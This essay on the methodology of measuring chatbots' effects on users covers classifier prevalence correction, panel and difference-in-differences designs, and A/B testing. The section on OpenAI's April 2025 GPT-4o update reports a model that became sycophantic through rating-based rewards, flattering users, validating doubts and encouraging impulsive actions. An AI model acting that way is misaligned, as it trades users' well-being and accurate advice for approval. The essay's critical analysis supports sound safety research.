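OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Medicine also supplies a correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. If p is the true prevalence, the flagged share consists of true alarms and false ones:

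flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if every conversation were harmless, and the denominator adjusts for the classifier's mistakes on risky ones. In the example, the formula gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

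The correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. If researchers believed it was 99.6% when it was 99.5%, they would estimate a prevalence of 0.21%, about twice the true value. If they believed it was 99.4%, the formula would give a negative prevalence. To measure a specificity of about 99.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to read and label about 76,000 harmless conversations.

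Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. In the example, reading 600 of them would be enough to show that about 15% are truly risky, give or take three percentage points. Multiplying 15% by the flagged share of 0.59% gives 0.09%, the share of all conversations that are risky and were flagged. Risky conversations that the classifier missed are harder to count, because only about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is risky and a random sample would contain very few. Researchers can instead sample more heavily from the conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, then weight the results to match the full sample.

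All this requires people to read conversations, which the system was designed to avoid. They can read conversations from users who have agreed to it, but the classifier may make different mistakes on those conversations than on everyone else's.

### How accurate are the Claude figures?

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus's grades were within one severity level of a human's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because there are only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe", and random guessing would succeed 62.5% of the time if the human grades were evenly spread. More importantly, the measure counts it as agreement when a human grades a conversation "moderate" and the model grades it "severe", but the headline figure of 0.076% depends on telling those two levels apart.

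The exact grades matched 74% of the time. The test used 350 grades, but they came from only 50 conversations, each graded on seven scales. Only one person labelled the conversations, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That was a different task, but it suggests that a 74% match may not be far below what two people would achieve.

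A sample of 50 conversations is far too small to detect a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which would be enough to produce some 1,100 false cases of severe reality distortion among the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen, nearly as many as the study found. Even if Opus had wrongly graded none of the 50 as severe, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 6%. The test conversations also do not represent ordinary traffic, because they were all in English, came from users who had rated them, and deliberately included extra severe cases.

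Most of the grader's mistakes were by a single level, so many of the cases wrongly graded "severe" among the 1,140 would be moderate, which is still worrying. But the study's narrow confidence intervals (0.045% to 0.052% for actual reality distortion, for example) account only for sampling error, not for grading mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not give high-precision estimates.

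The screen affects the estimate less. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it kept 88% of those in which Opus flagged anything moderate or severe. If it lost severe cases at the same rate, correcting for the loss would raise the estimate from 0.076% to only about 0.086%. However, the test compared one Claude model with another, so it cannot reveal anything that both miss, such as sarcasm or a slang term for self-harm.

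The groups can reveal flagging mistakes. In many conversations that Opus had flagged because users treated the AI as a master, Sharma and colleagues found that users had instead ordered the AI to call them "Master". They also found 15 to 20 cases of "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or AI replies. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Designers can use a handful of such groups to find what to fix, but not to estimate an error rate.

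### User approval and the rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Users rated conversations much less favorably when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it.

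The pattern held across topics, so generous ratings from people who discuss relationships can't fully explain it. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies. Still, the finding shows that a company cannot rely on thumbs-down ratings to find these conversations, because it would mostly find users who had already noticed the problem.

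The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers do not conclude that the models caused the rise, and they are right not to, because it continued over several months and we would expect a new model to cause a sudden jump. Risky topics became more common during the year, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change of topics cannot explain the whole rise. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. People may also have stopped leaving angry ratings about broken code as Claude made fewer basic errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings even if nothing else had changed.

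Changes in the flagged share are also a poor guide to changes in the prevalence of rare events. In the earlier example, if the true prevalence doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 0.59% to 0.68%, because most flags are false alarms. A fall in specificity from 99.5% to 99.4% would produce nearly the same rise with no change in risk. A new model's style can easily change specificity by that much. For example, a chatbot that starts calling everyone "my friend" may set off a classifier for attachment whether or not its users feel attached. Each time a company changes its model, it therefore needs to check a fresh sample of flags by hand before comparing the new rate with the old one.

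### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues followed two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and looked for emotional content in their spoken conversations with the model. The "power users" had each been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the controls were a random sample of its users. Automated classifiers produced about 36 million labels for more than 3 million conversations, and the researchers stored only the labels.

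Most people's conversations were emotionally neutral. For most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, a typical classifier flagged fewer than 1% of their conversations or none. It flagged conversations regularly for the top tenth of users, and for a few people it flagged more than half. Phang and colleagues therefore urge others to study the heaviest users separately.

They also fitted a straight line to the daily rate of each power user with at least 14 days of use. Most of the lines were flat or falling. The falling lines are weak evidence that people grow less attached, because users entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, perhaps during a crisis, and some would have returned to normal whatever ChatGPT did. The minority of lines that rose are just as ambiguous, because the researchers didn't know about bereavements, break-ups or other events in these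 people's lives.

The survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Its 11 questions included whether people considered ChatGPT a friend and whether they would be upset if its voice changed. Power users agreed slightly more often with both, but only a minority in either group called it a friend. Only around 400 people had both answered the survey and had enough conversations in English to compare their answers with classifier scores. Of these, people who called ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often.

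In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The category is meant to capture people whose attachment to ChatGPT comes at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people.

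OpenAI did not publish a sensitivity or specificity with these estimates, so outsiders cannot apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. If its system wrongly flagged one unattached user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two thirds of the 0.15%. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved and that later estimates might not be comparable with these.

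OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of emotional reliance. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company reported that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours straight. But long sessions are a poor measure of dependence, for the same reasons that time spent on a product is a poor measure of benefit.

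The figures for Claude and ChatGPT also differ in that the first count conversations and the second count users. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are risky and that everyone has 20 conversations a week. If the risky ones are scattered at random, about 2% of users will have at least one each week. If they all come from people whose every conversation is risky, only 0.1% of users will. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they cannot tell how many people had the 1,140 severe conversations they found.

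The estimate also depends on the choice of a week as the time window. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, 0.15% of weekly users might remain about 0.15% over a year, which would mean a small group has a lasting problem. If different people did so each week, the yearly figure could approach 8%, which would mean a large group each showed signs for only a week. A company could tell these cases apart by counting how many of this week's flagged users it had also flagged a month earlier.

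### What the logs leave out

A transcript contains only what the user chose to type or say. A user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot, and one who complains of having no friends may be exaggerating after a bad evening. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limits, since the tool cannot show how conversations affect what users do.

Chat logs also miss people who leave. A user who quits in disgust or ends up in hospital has no further conversations to sample, so the monthly figures can improve because harmed people have left. People who become dependent, on the other hand, stay and talk more, so they are overrepresented in any random sample of conversations. A snapshot cannot show which of these opposing biases is larger. Tracking a fixed group of users from the start and reporting how many disappear helps, but learning why they left requires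 a survey that reaches them elsewhere.

Harm that builds up over many conversations is hard to detect when a model grades them one at a time. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Researchers can link a person's conversations through an account identifier, as Phang and colleagues did, though this makes the data more sensitive. Even a full history from one service may be incomplete. The *New York Times* article that Faisal summarizes follows a man who uses both ChatGPT and Claude to polish his dating profile, interpret messages and analyse his dates, so neither company can see all the advice he gets.

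Finally, logs don't show what users would have done without the AI, and comparisons between groups of users can be confounded. In a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers for emotional cues were triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the accompanying trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional with the chatbot. The difference in the logs is more likely due to people choosing voice when they wanted an emotional conversation.

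## Inferring cause without randomization

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier than light users. This pattern also appeared in the 981-person trial by Fang and colleagues, where the researchers randomized the kind of chatbot but let people choose how long to use it. Chatbots may be making people lonely, but the correlation could have other causes.

| Rival explanation | Example | What helps to rule it out |
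|---|---|---|
| Reverse causation | Lonely people go looking for a chatbot | Measuring loneliness before the chatbot use |
| A lasting difference between people | An anxious temperament makes people both lonely and fond of chatbots | Comparing people with their own past |
| An event | A break-up leaves someone lonely, with free evenings | A comparison group that went through similar events, or a change that users did not choose |
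| Selection | Unhappy heavy users answer the survey and happy ones don't bother | Recruiting people early and tracing those who leave |
| A shared bias in the answers | A gloomy day colours what people say about both their loneliness and their chatbot habits | Usage records in place of self-reports |

### One survey, with donated chats

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories totaling 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study, the final version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, in 2026.

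The researchers identified companionship in three ways: by people's main purpose in using chatbots, the words they chose to describe the relationship, and their donated chats. In their descriptions, 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner". *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* attributes figures of 11.8% and 92.9% to students, but both come from this sample of adults. They differ because 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose over entertainment, productivity and curiosity, whereas 92.9% of chat donors had at least one companionship-style conversation.

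On all three measures, companionship was associated with lower well-being. People who gave companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than others who used chatbots just as intensively. The gap was wider among intensive users and among those more willing to confide in chatbots. However, these last two findings rest on roughly 130 people, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship.

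More intensive use in general went with higher well-being, but this may not contradict the idea that heavy users are lonelier. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, only one of the seven questions on the intensity scale is about time spent. Another is about whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots. Cheerful people who readily agree with statements could score high on both intensity and well-being, regardless of how chatbots affect them.

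The result also depends on what the researchers hold constant. The gap for people whose main purpose was companionship was 0.48 points with intensity held constant. It fell to 0.22 points, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero, in a model that instead included the number of close friends and relatives. If people turn to companions because they have few friends, friendship is a confounder and researchers should adjust for it. But adjusting for friendship hides part of the harm if using companions causes people to lose friends. It is hard to say which model is better because a single survey can't show which came first.

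Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes had the same difficulty in their study of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model explained about half the variation in loneliness. Chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were among the factors that mattered. It makes sense to adjust for neuroticism, which was probably there before the chatbot, but not for problematic use, which can only come afterwards.

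Donated chats add a selection problem. Donors had lower well-being than other participants, confided more in chatbots, and chose which conversations to share. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's probability of donating and adjusts the main result accordingly. It works best when something affects donation but not well-being, such as a randomly varied payment. Their model of donation used only age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. All of these could affect well-being too, so the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions that nobody can check.

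Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports the study under a causal headline, but the researchers write that they cannot establish causality and that people with low well-being may simply be more likely to seek out companions.

### The same users a year later

Surveying the same people a second time should help, because it shows who was already unhappy at the first survey. Zhang and colleagues followed up with Character.AI users after about twelve months and found that heavier use did not directly predict later well-being once they adjusted for well-being at the start. The coefficient was −0.03, well within what chance would produce.

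The researchers did find an indirect association. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those still using chatbots heavily at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as support for displacement, in which time with chatbots replaces time with people. But they measured time with people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and current well-being, so the key associations still come from a single point in time. Someone who lost a job in the tenth month might stay at home, use a chatbot more and feel worse without the chatbot having caused any of it.

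Almost 63% of the participants did not return, mostly because about 60% of the original sample were no longer active on the website where they were recruited. People who had been happier at the start or had used chatbots more intensively were also less likely to return. The study therefore lost a disproportionate number of happy heavy users, whose later answers could have been the strongest evidence against its conclusion. The Heckman correction is more credible here than for the donated chats because the researchers could use the number of tasks people had previously completed on the website, which strongly predicted who returned and probably has little to do with well-being.

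### Cross-lagged panels

With several surveys, researchers can test both directions at once. A cross-lagged analysis fits two equations:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now + error

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now + error

The coefficients b and d are the cross-lagged effects. If b is positive, then among people who are equally lonely now, those who use chatbots more will on average be lonelier at the next survey. If d is positive, then among people who use chatbots equally now, those who are lonelier will on average use them more at the next survey.

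Folk and Dunn surveyed their panel four times, four months apart. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In any given survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially, for example to ask for advice on a life decision or to have regular conversations. Folk and Dunn found a positive d with both measures, but a positive b only with the single question about emotional isolation, not with the broader measure of social connection.

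They also asked about events that might increase both loneliness and chatbot use. People who had been through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though an illness or a slow falling-out with a friend still could.

The answer may have changed with the measure because chatbots can affect passing feelings of isolation more easily than people's stable view of how connected they are, as Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. This is plausible, and it would mean that the harm is real but shallow, at least over a year.

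Noise in the single question could produce the same pattern, at least in the simple equations above. Suppose nobody's loneliness ever changes and chatbots have no effect on it, but loneliness and chatbot use have a correlation of 0.3. If the question measures loneliness with a reliability of 0.6, b will still be about 0.10. This is because adjusting for one noisy answer accounts for only part of the differences in people's real loneliness, and chatbot use predicts some of the rest. With a reliability of 0.9, b would be about 0.03, which a panel of 2,000 people could easily miss.

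In 2015, the methodologist Ellen Hamaker and colleagues proposed a better model, which gives each person their own average. It tests whether people become lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. This removes the effects of lasting differences between people, including the false effect in the example. Folk and Dunn describe their results as increases in use that predicted increases in loneliness, which suggests they made this kind of comparison. If so, noise is less of a worry. But no cross-lagged model removes the effect of an unmeasured cause that changes over time, such as depression that leads someone first to use a chatbot and then to withdraw from friends. Surveys four months apart would also mostly miss a harm that appears within two weeks and fades within two months.

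### Difference-in-differences

In all these studies, people decided for themselves when to use chatbots more. In a natural experiment, someone else makes the change. Suppose that a company adds long-term memory to its companion app in Ireland in March and in Scotland in September. Between February and August, the average loneliness of its Irish users on the long UCLA form rises from 42 to 44, while that of its Scottish users rises from 40 to 41. The difference-in-differences estimate is the Irish change minus the Scottish change:

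effect = (44 − 42) − (41 − 40) = 1 point

Irish users were lonelier to begin with, but this difference cancels out because the method compares only changes. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a global news event, also cancels out. Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression, which gives the same answer in this simple case and can also adjust for other variables.

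The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new feature, loneliness in Ireland would also have risen by one point. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can check whether loneliness rose and fell together in the two countries in earlier months. New Zealand would be a poor comparison, since between February and August it goes from summer to winter while Ireland does the reverse. Even Scotland could be a poor comparison if a heatwave or a bitter election affected only Ireland that summer. Surveying more users would not solve this problem, because a million users in two countries still provide only one comparison between countries.

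Four kinds of event lend themselves to this method, with different weaknesses.

| Event | Possible comparison group | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered launch | Regions still waiting for the product | The company may launch first where it expects demand to grow |
| Model update | Users of another company's chatbot, or light users of the same one | Warmth, accuracy and speed may all change on the same day |
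| Outage | Users in regions where the service kept working | A few hours can reveal distress or a change of plans, but not lasting loneliness |
| Feature removal | Users of the app who never used the feature | Losing a feature is not the opposite of gaining it |

Light users are a convenient comparison group for estimating how a model update affects heavy users, but they get the update too. If it harms them a little, subtracting their change from the heavy users' change will make the harm to heavy users look smaller than it is.

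Staggered launches can hide harm in a less obvious way, when the comparison region already has the feature. After September, for example, an analyst might use Ireland as the comparison for Scotland. Suppose that memory adds one point of loneliness in the first six months and another in the next six. The feature then raises loneliness by one point in both countries over the same period, so the estimated effect is zero. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each region only with regions that do not yet have the feature.

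### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied difference-in-differences to the companion app Replika. They found Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, and collected their posts from the year before and the year after. The three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in forums about films and cute animals.

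To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of belonging to the Replika group given their earlier posts. They based the score on how often people posted, which words they used and how much distress they had already expressed. Limiting the comparison to people with similar scores left 1,984 Replika users. The researchers then used classifiers to estimate the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

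All three rose more among Replika users than in any comparison group, by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points for loneliness, 1.3 to 1.8 for depression and 0.6 to 1.4 for suicidal thoughts. Other results depended on the comparison group. Replika users' posting frequency rose relative to people interested in voice assistants but fell relative to the other two groups. Language about grief increased relative to both groups of AI users but not relative to people who posted about films and animals. A study with only one comparison group could have reported any of these other results as the effect of Replika.

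The agreement on loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts is more persuasive, but it may partly reflect where people were posting. By construction, nobody had posted in a Replika forum before their starting date. The researchers collected people's entire posting histories, so the later posts appear to include those in Replika forums. Someone who joins a forum about AI companions will probably write more about companionship and loneliness even if nothing else in their life has changed. A simple test would be to repeat the analysis without the Replika forum posts.

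The timing of adoption is also a problem. In the study's interviews with 18 companion users, participants often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A failing marriage may make a person's next year worse whether or not they use Replika. In that case the parallel-trends assumption fails when people join, even if the groups had followed closely matching trends until then.

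The researchers also selected Replika users from posts written since January 2023. Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023. Some people may have first posted in a Replika forum to protest the removal, and their distress would then partly reflect losing a companion they already had.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study by Yuan and colleagues one of the first causal, long-term examinations of the subject. They write that their study cannot establish true causality, and they consider randomizing the use of AI companions neither practical nor ethical. Their view of randomization seems too pessimistic, given the trials by Fang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues.

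### When a companion changes or disappears

The company behind Replika, not its users, chose to make the February 2023 update, after Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that customers felt their companion's identity had been discontinued, and that this perception predicted mourning.

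Boles describes a later study in which De Freitas's team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two chatbot updates. The share of negative posts in the Replika forum rose from 13% to 38% after an update removed erotic role play. In the ChatGPT forum, it rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor. Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

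These jumps are too large and sudden to be explained by the season or a slow trend. But they are percentages of posts, not of people. Angry users post more after an update, contented ones may not post, and newcomers arrive to complain, so a small minority could produce most of the rise. De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly than people on Reddit. Following the same accounts through the update would show how many people became upset, at least among those who post.

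OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o created a better opportunity to infer cause. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that the company cut off most users' access in August 2025, restored the model after protests, and scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. If distress in the same people rose at the removal, fell at the return and rose again at the shutdown, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. The article also describes Huiqian Lai's study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest, which found that users grieved as people do for a dead friend. These posts help describe the grief, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because a protest hashtag selects people who are upset.

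Reactions may also depend on how people understand the change. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, analysed communities of companion users and found that it mattered whether people saw the ending as final and how human they considered the companion. Researchers may therefore learn little about a permanent closure from a brief outage.

Even a precise measurement of how people react to losing a companion does not show whether having one was good or bad for them. Suppose people average 50 on a loneliness scale before they use a companion. If the companion is good for them, their average might fall to 45 while they use it and rise to 55 when they lose it. If it is bad for them, their average might rise to 65 and then to 75. A study that starts just before the loss would find a rise of 10 points in both cases. Smokers also feel worse for a while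 after they quit, but this is not evidence that smoking was good for them.

A long follow-up could distinguish the two cases. If everyone's loneliness eventually returned to 50, people who had the good companion would end up lonelier than they were with it, and people who had the bad one would end up less lonely. But this test fails if the companion did lasting damage, such as driving away friends who never came back. These events do measure emotional dependence, because distress at separation is part of its definition.

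### Checks that a reader can apply

One check is to repeat the analysis with a placebo outcome, one that the supposed cause could not plausibly affect. After other researchers reported that obesity spreads between friends, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed in 2008 that similar methods made acne, headaches and even height appear to spread. For the Replika study, one could count posts about car trouble. If these also became more common after people joined a Replika forum, the method would be picking up something other than Replika's effect. Loneliness measured before people started using a chatbot can also serve as a placebo outcome, since their later use could not have affected it.

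Researchers can test the timing with a placebo date. In the Irish example, they could pretend the company launched the feature a year earlier and repeat the calculation with older data. The result should be close to zero. If it is one point, the original result means little. For the Replika update, they could compare the 30 days before and after many ordinary dates. If negative posts never jump by 25 percentage points around those dates, normal fluctuations are unlikely to explain the jump in February 2023. Yuan and colleagues use the term "placebo date" differently, for the starting dates they assigned to people in the film and animal forums.

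Finally, readers can ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple measure in 2017, the E-value. If heavy users are RR times as likely to be lonely as light users, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To explain away the association, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both heavy use and loneliness by a risk ratio of at least the E-value, beyond what the researchers adjusted for. If its link with one were weaker, its link with the other would have to be stronger. Smokers are roughly ten times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, which gives an E-value of 19.5. Hardly any hidden factor could be that strongly linked to both smoking and lung cancer, which is one reason scientists could accept that smoking causes lung cancer without a randomized trial.

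Diffuse harms are much easier to attribute to confounding. An effect of 0.1 SD corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.1 and an E-value of about 1.4, so a confounder could account for the whole effect if it made people 1.4 times as likely to use a chatbot heavily and 1.4 times as likely to be lonely. Living alone or being mildly depressed could plausibly do both. Surveying ten million people instead of a thousand would narrow the confidence interval but would not rule out such a confounder.

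## Running an A/B test that can detect harm to users

AI companies can avoid much of the confounding in surveys and natural experiments by running A/B tests, which randomly assign each user a version of a chatbot. But most of these tests measure whether people like and use the product, and a version that harms users can do well on both measures.

### From assignment to launch

Software usually assigns users to groups, or arms, with a hash function, which turns each account's ID and the name of the test into a number that looks random, say from 0 to 99. Accounts numbered 0 to 9 might get the new version, while those numbered 10 to 19 keep the old one as controls. An account always gets the same number in the same test, so its user stays in one arm throughout. The next test has a different name, so it divides users differently.

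The company then checks the sizes of the arms. If it meant to split a million users equally but finds 510,000 in one arm and 490,000 in the other, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The cause is probably a bug, such as a crash that stops the software from recording some users.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested models that play invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each arm typically got 10% of traffic, and the researchers compared the arms after a week. Their main outcomes were engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) and engagement depth (how much the engaged users did). Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The eighth left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, and the researchers treated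 it as a failure, although a model that persuaded lonely users to spend more evenings with friends might have produced the same results.

The depth measure also leaves out users who didn't engage. If a new version attracts many casual users, average depth can fall even though nobody chats less. A measure of harm that left out people who quit would be biased by differential drop-out, so a company looking for harm needs to follow everyone it assigned to a version.

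A/B tests take time and traffic, so companies also try to predict the results. Li, Nath and colleagues (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026) trained a classifier at Meta to estimate whether a user would start another session within six hours. They combined its scores with other information to predict the results of week-long engagement tests. In 113 comparisons from eight later tests, the combined method never predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction. Because these tests measured engagement rather than benefit, the same approach could help predict harm only if companies first measured harm in enough tests to learn from.

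### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of an A/B test that supported the wrong decision. The company says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

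The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from becoming sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

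OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations concentrated on other dangers, such as malicious users, and none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Experts also talked with the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

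OpenAI chose the numbers over the experts' impressions, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

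OpenAI said the launch was the wrong decision and promised to let problems with personality, deception or reliability block future launches even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates.

### What employees told the press

Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates for the April update and that a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Their account matches OpenAI's on the main events but adds some claims that the company's posts do not confirm.

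| Question | What employees told the *Times* | OpenAI's published account |
|---|---|---|
| Did users in the A/B test like the new version? | They preferred its replies | They seemed to like it |
| Did they come back more often? | They were more likely to return daily, according to four employees | Usage patterns were among the measures, but the company gives no results |
| Did testers have doubts? | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off | Some expert testers thought so |
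| Did anyone identify sycophancy before the launch? | Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss it | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it |
| What went wrong in training? | Replies that users liked got too much weight | Ratings contributed, along with other changes |

A higher return rate could mean that people were becoming dependent on a flattering chatbot while the test counted this as success, but it doesn't show dependence on its own. The *Times* called daily and weekly return rates "an important measuring stick" at OpenAI, and The Decoder later went further, describing them as the company's decisive measures of success. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Times* that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

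The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't use these cases to estimate the harm done by HH, because it was available to everyone for only a few days. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention measuring well-being in the A/B test, so we don't know whether HH was already making test users worse off.

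The version that replaced HH may not have been a reliable baseline either. OpenAI went back to GG, an update from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. A test of HH against GG could show only whether HH was worse than a version that may already have been too flattering.

### Measuring more than approval

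Adding users to the April test would not have helped, because sycophancy improved the outcomes it measured. If 5% of GG's replies and 10% of HH's had been sycophantic, a test using a reliable classifier would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference with only about 430 replies from each arm.

OpenAI has since made such a measurement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Emotional dependency was harder to measure because it appeared to be rare. In October 2025, OpenAI added offline evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health, which check whether replies break the company's rules but not whether users become more dependent.

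To learn about users' lives, a company has to ask them. Suppose it invites a million people in each arm to answer a short questionnaire, and 4% do. By the usual power formula, 40,000 answers per arm are enough to detect a difference of about 0.02 SD. However, the assignment is random only among the people invited, and the new version may change who answers.

Suppose a tenth of users are strongly attached to the chatbot and score 1 SD higher on a dependence scale than everyone else. In the control arm, 4% of each group answer the survey. The new version doesn't make anyone more dependent, but it makes attached users slightly more willing to talk about their chatbot, so 5% of them answer. They now make up 12.2% of respondents instead of 10%, so average dependence appears to have risen by 0.022 SD. This false effect is as large as the smallest real effect that the survey could reliably detect.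 If attached users became less willing to answer, the same bias could hide a real harm.

In the example, 41,000 people answer in one arm and 40,000 in the other, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Equal totals would not prove that the respondents are comparable, though, because the totals would also match if other users in the new arm answered slightly less often. The company can also use its records from before the test to check whether respondents in the two arms had similar habits, and weight the answers if they did not. Weighting can't correct for anything the records leave out, such as a recent divorce.

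A smaller survey with a high response rate would be a useful check on the large one. If the company randomly chooses 5,000 people per arm, pays them and keeps reminding them until 80% answer, the survey can only detect differences of about 0.06 SD or more, but its response bias will probably be much smaller than the large survey's. If the large survey finds a difference of 0.15 SD and the small one finds none, the company should suspect that the large survey's result comes from response bias.

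### Counting rare conversations

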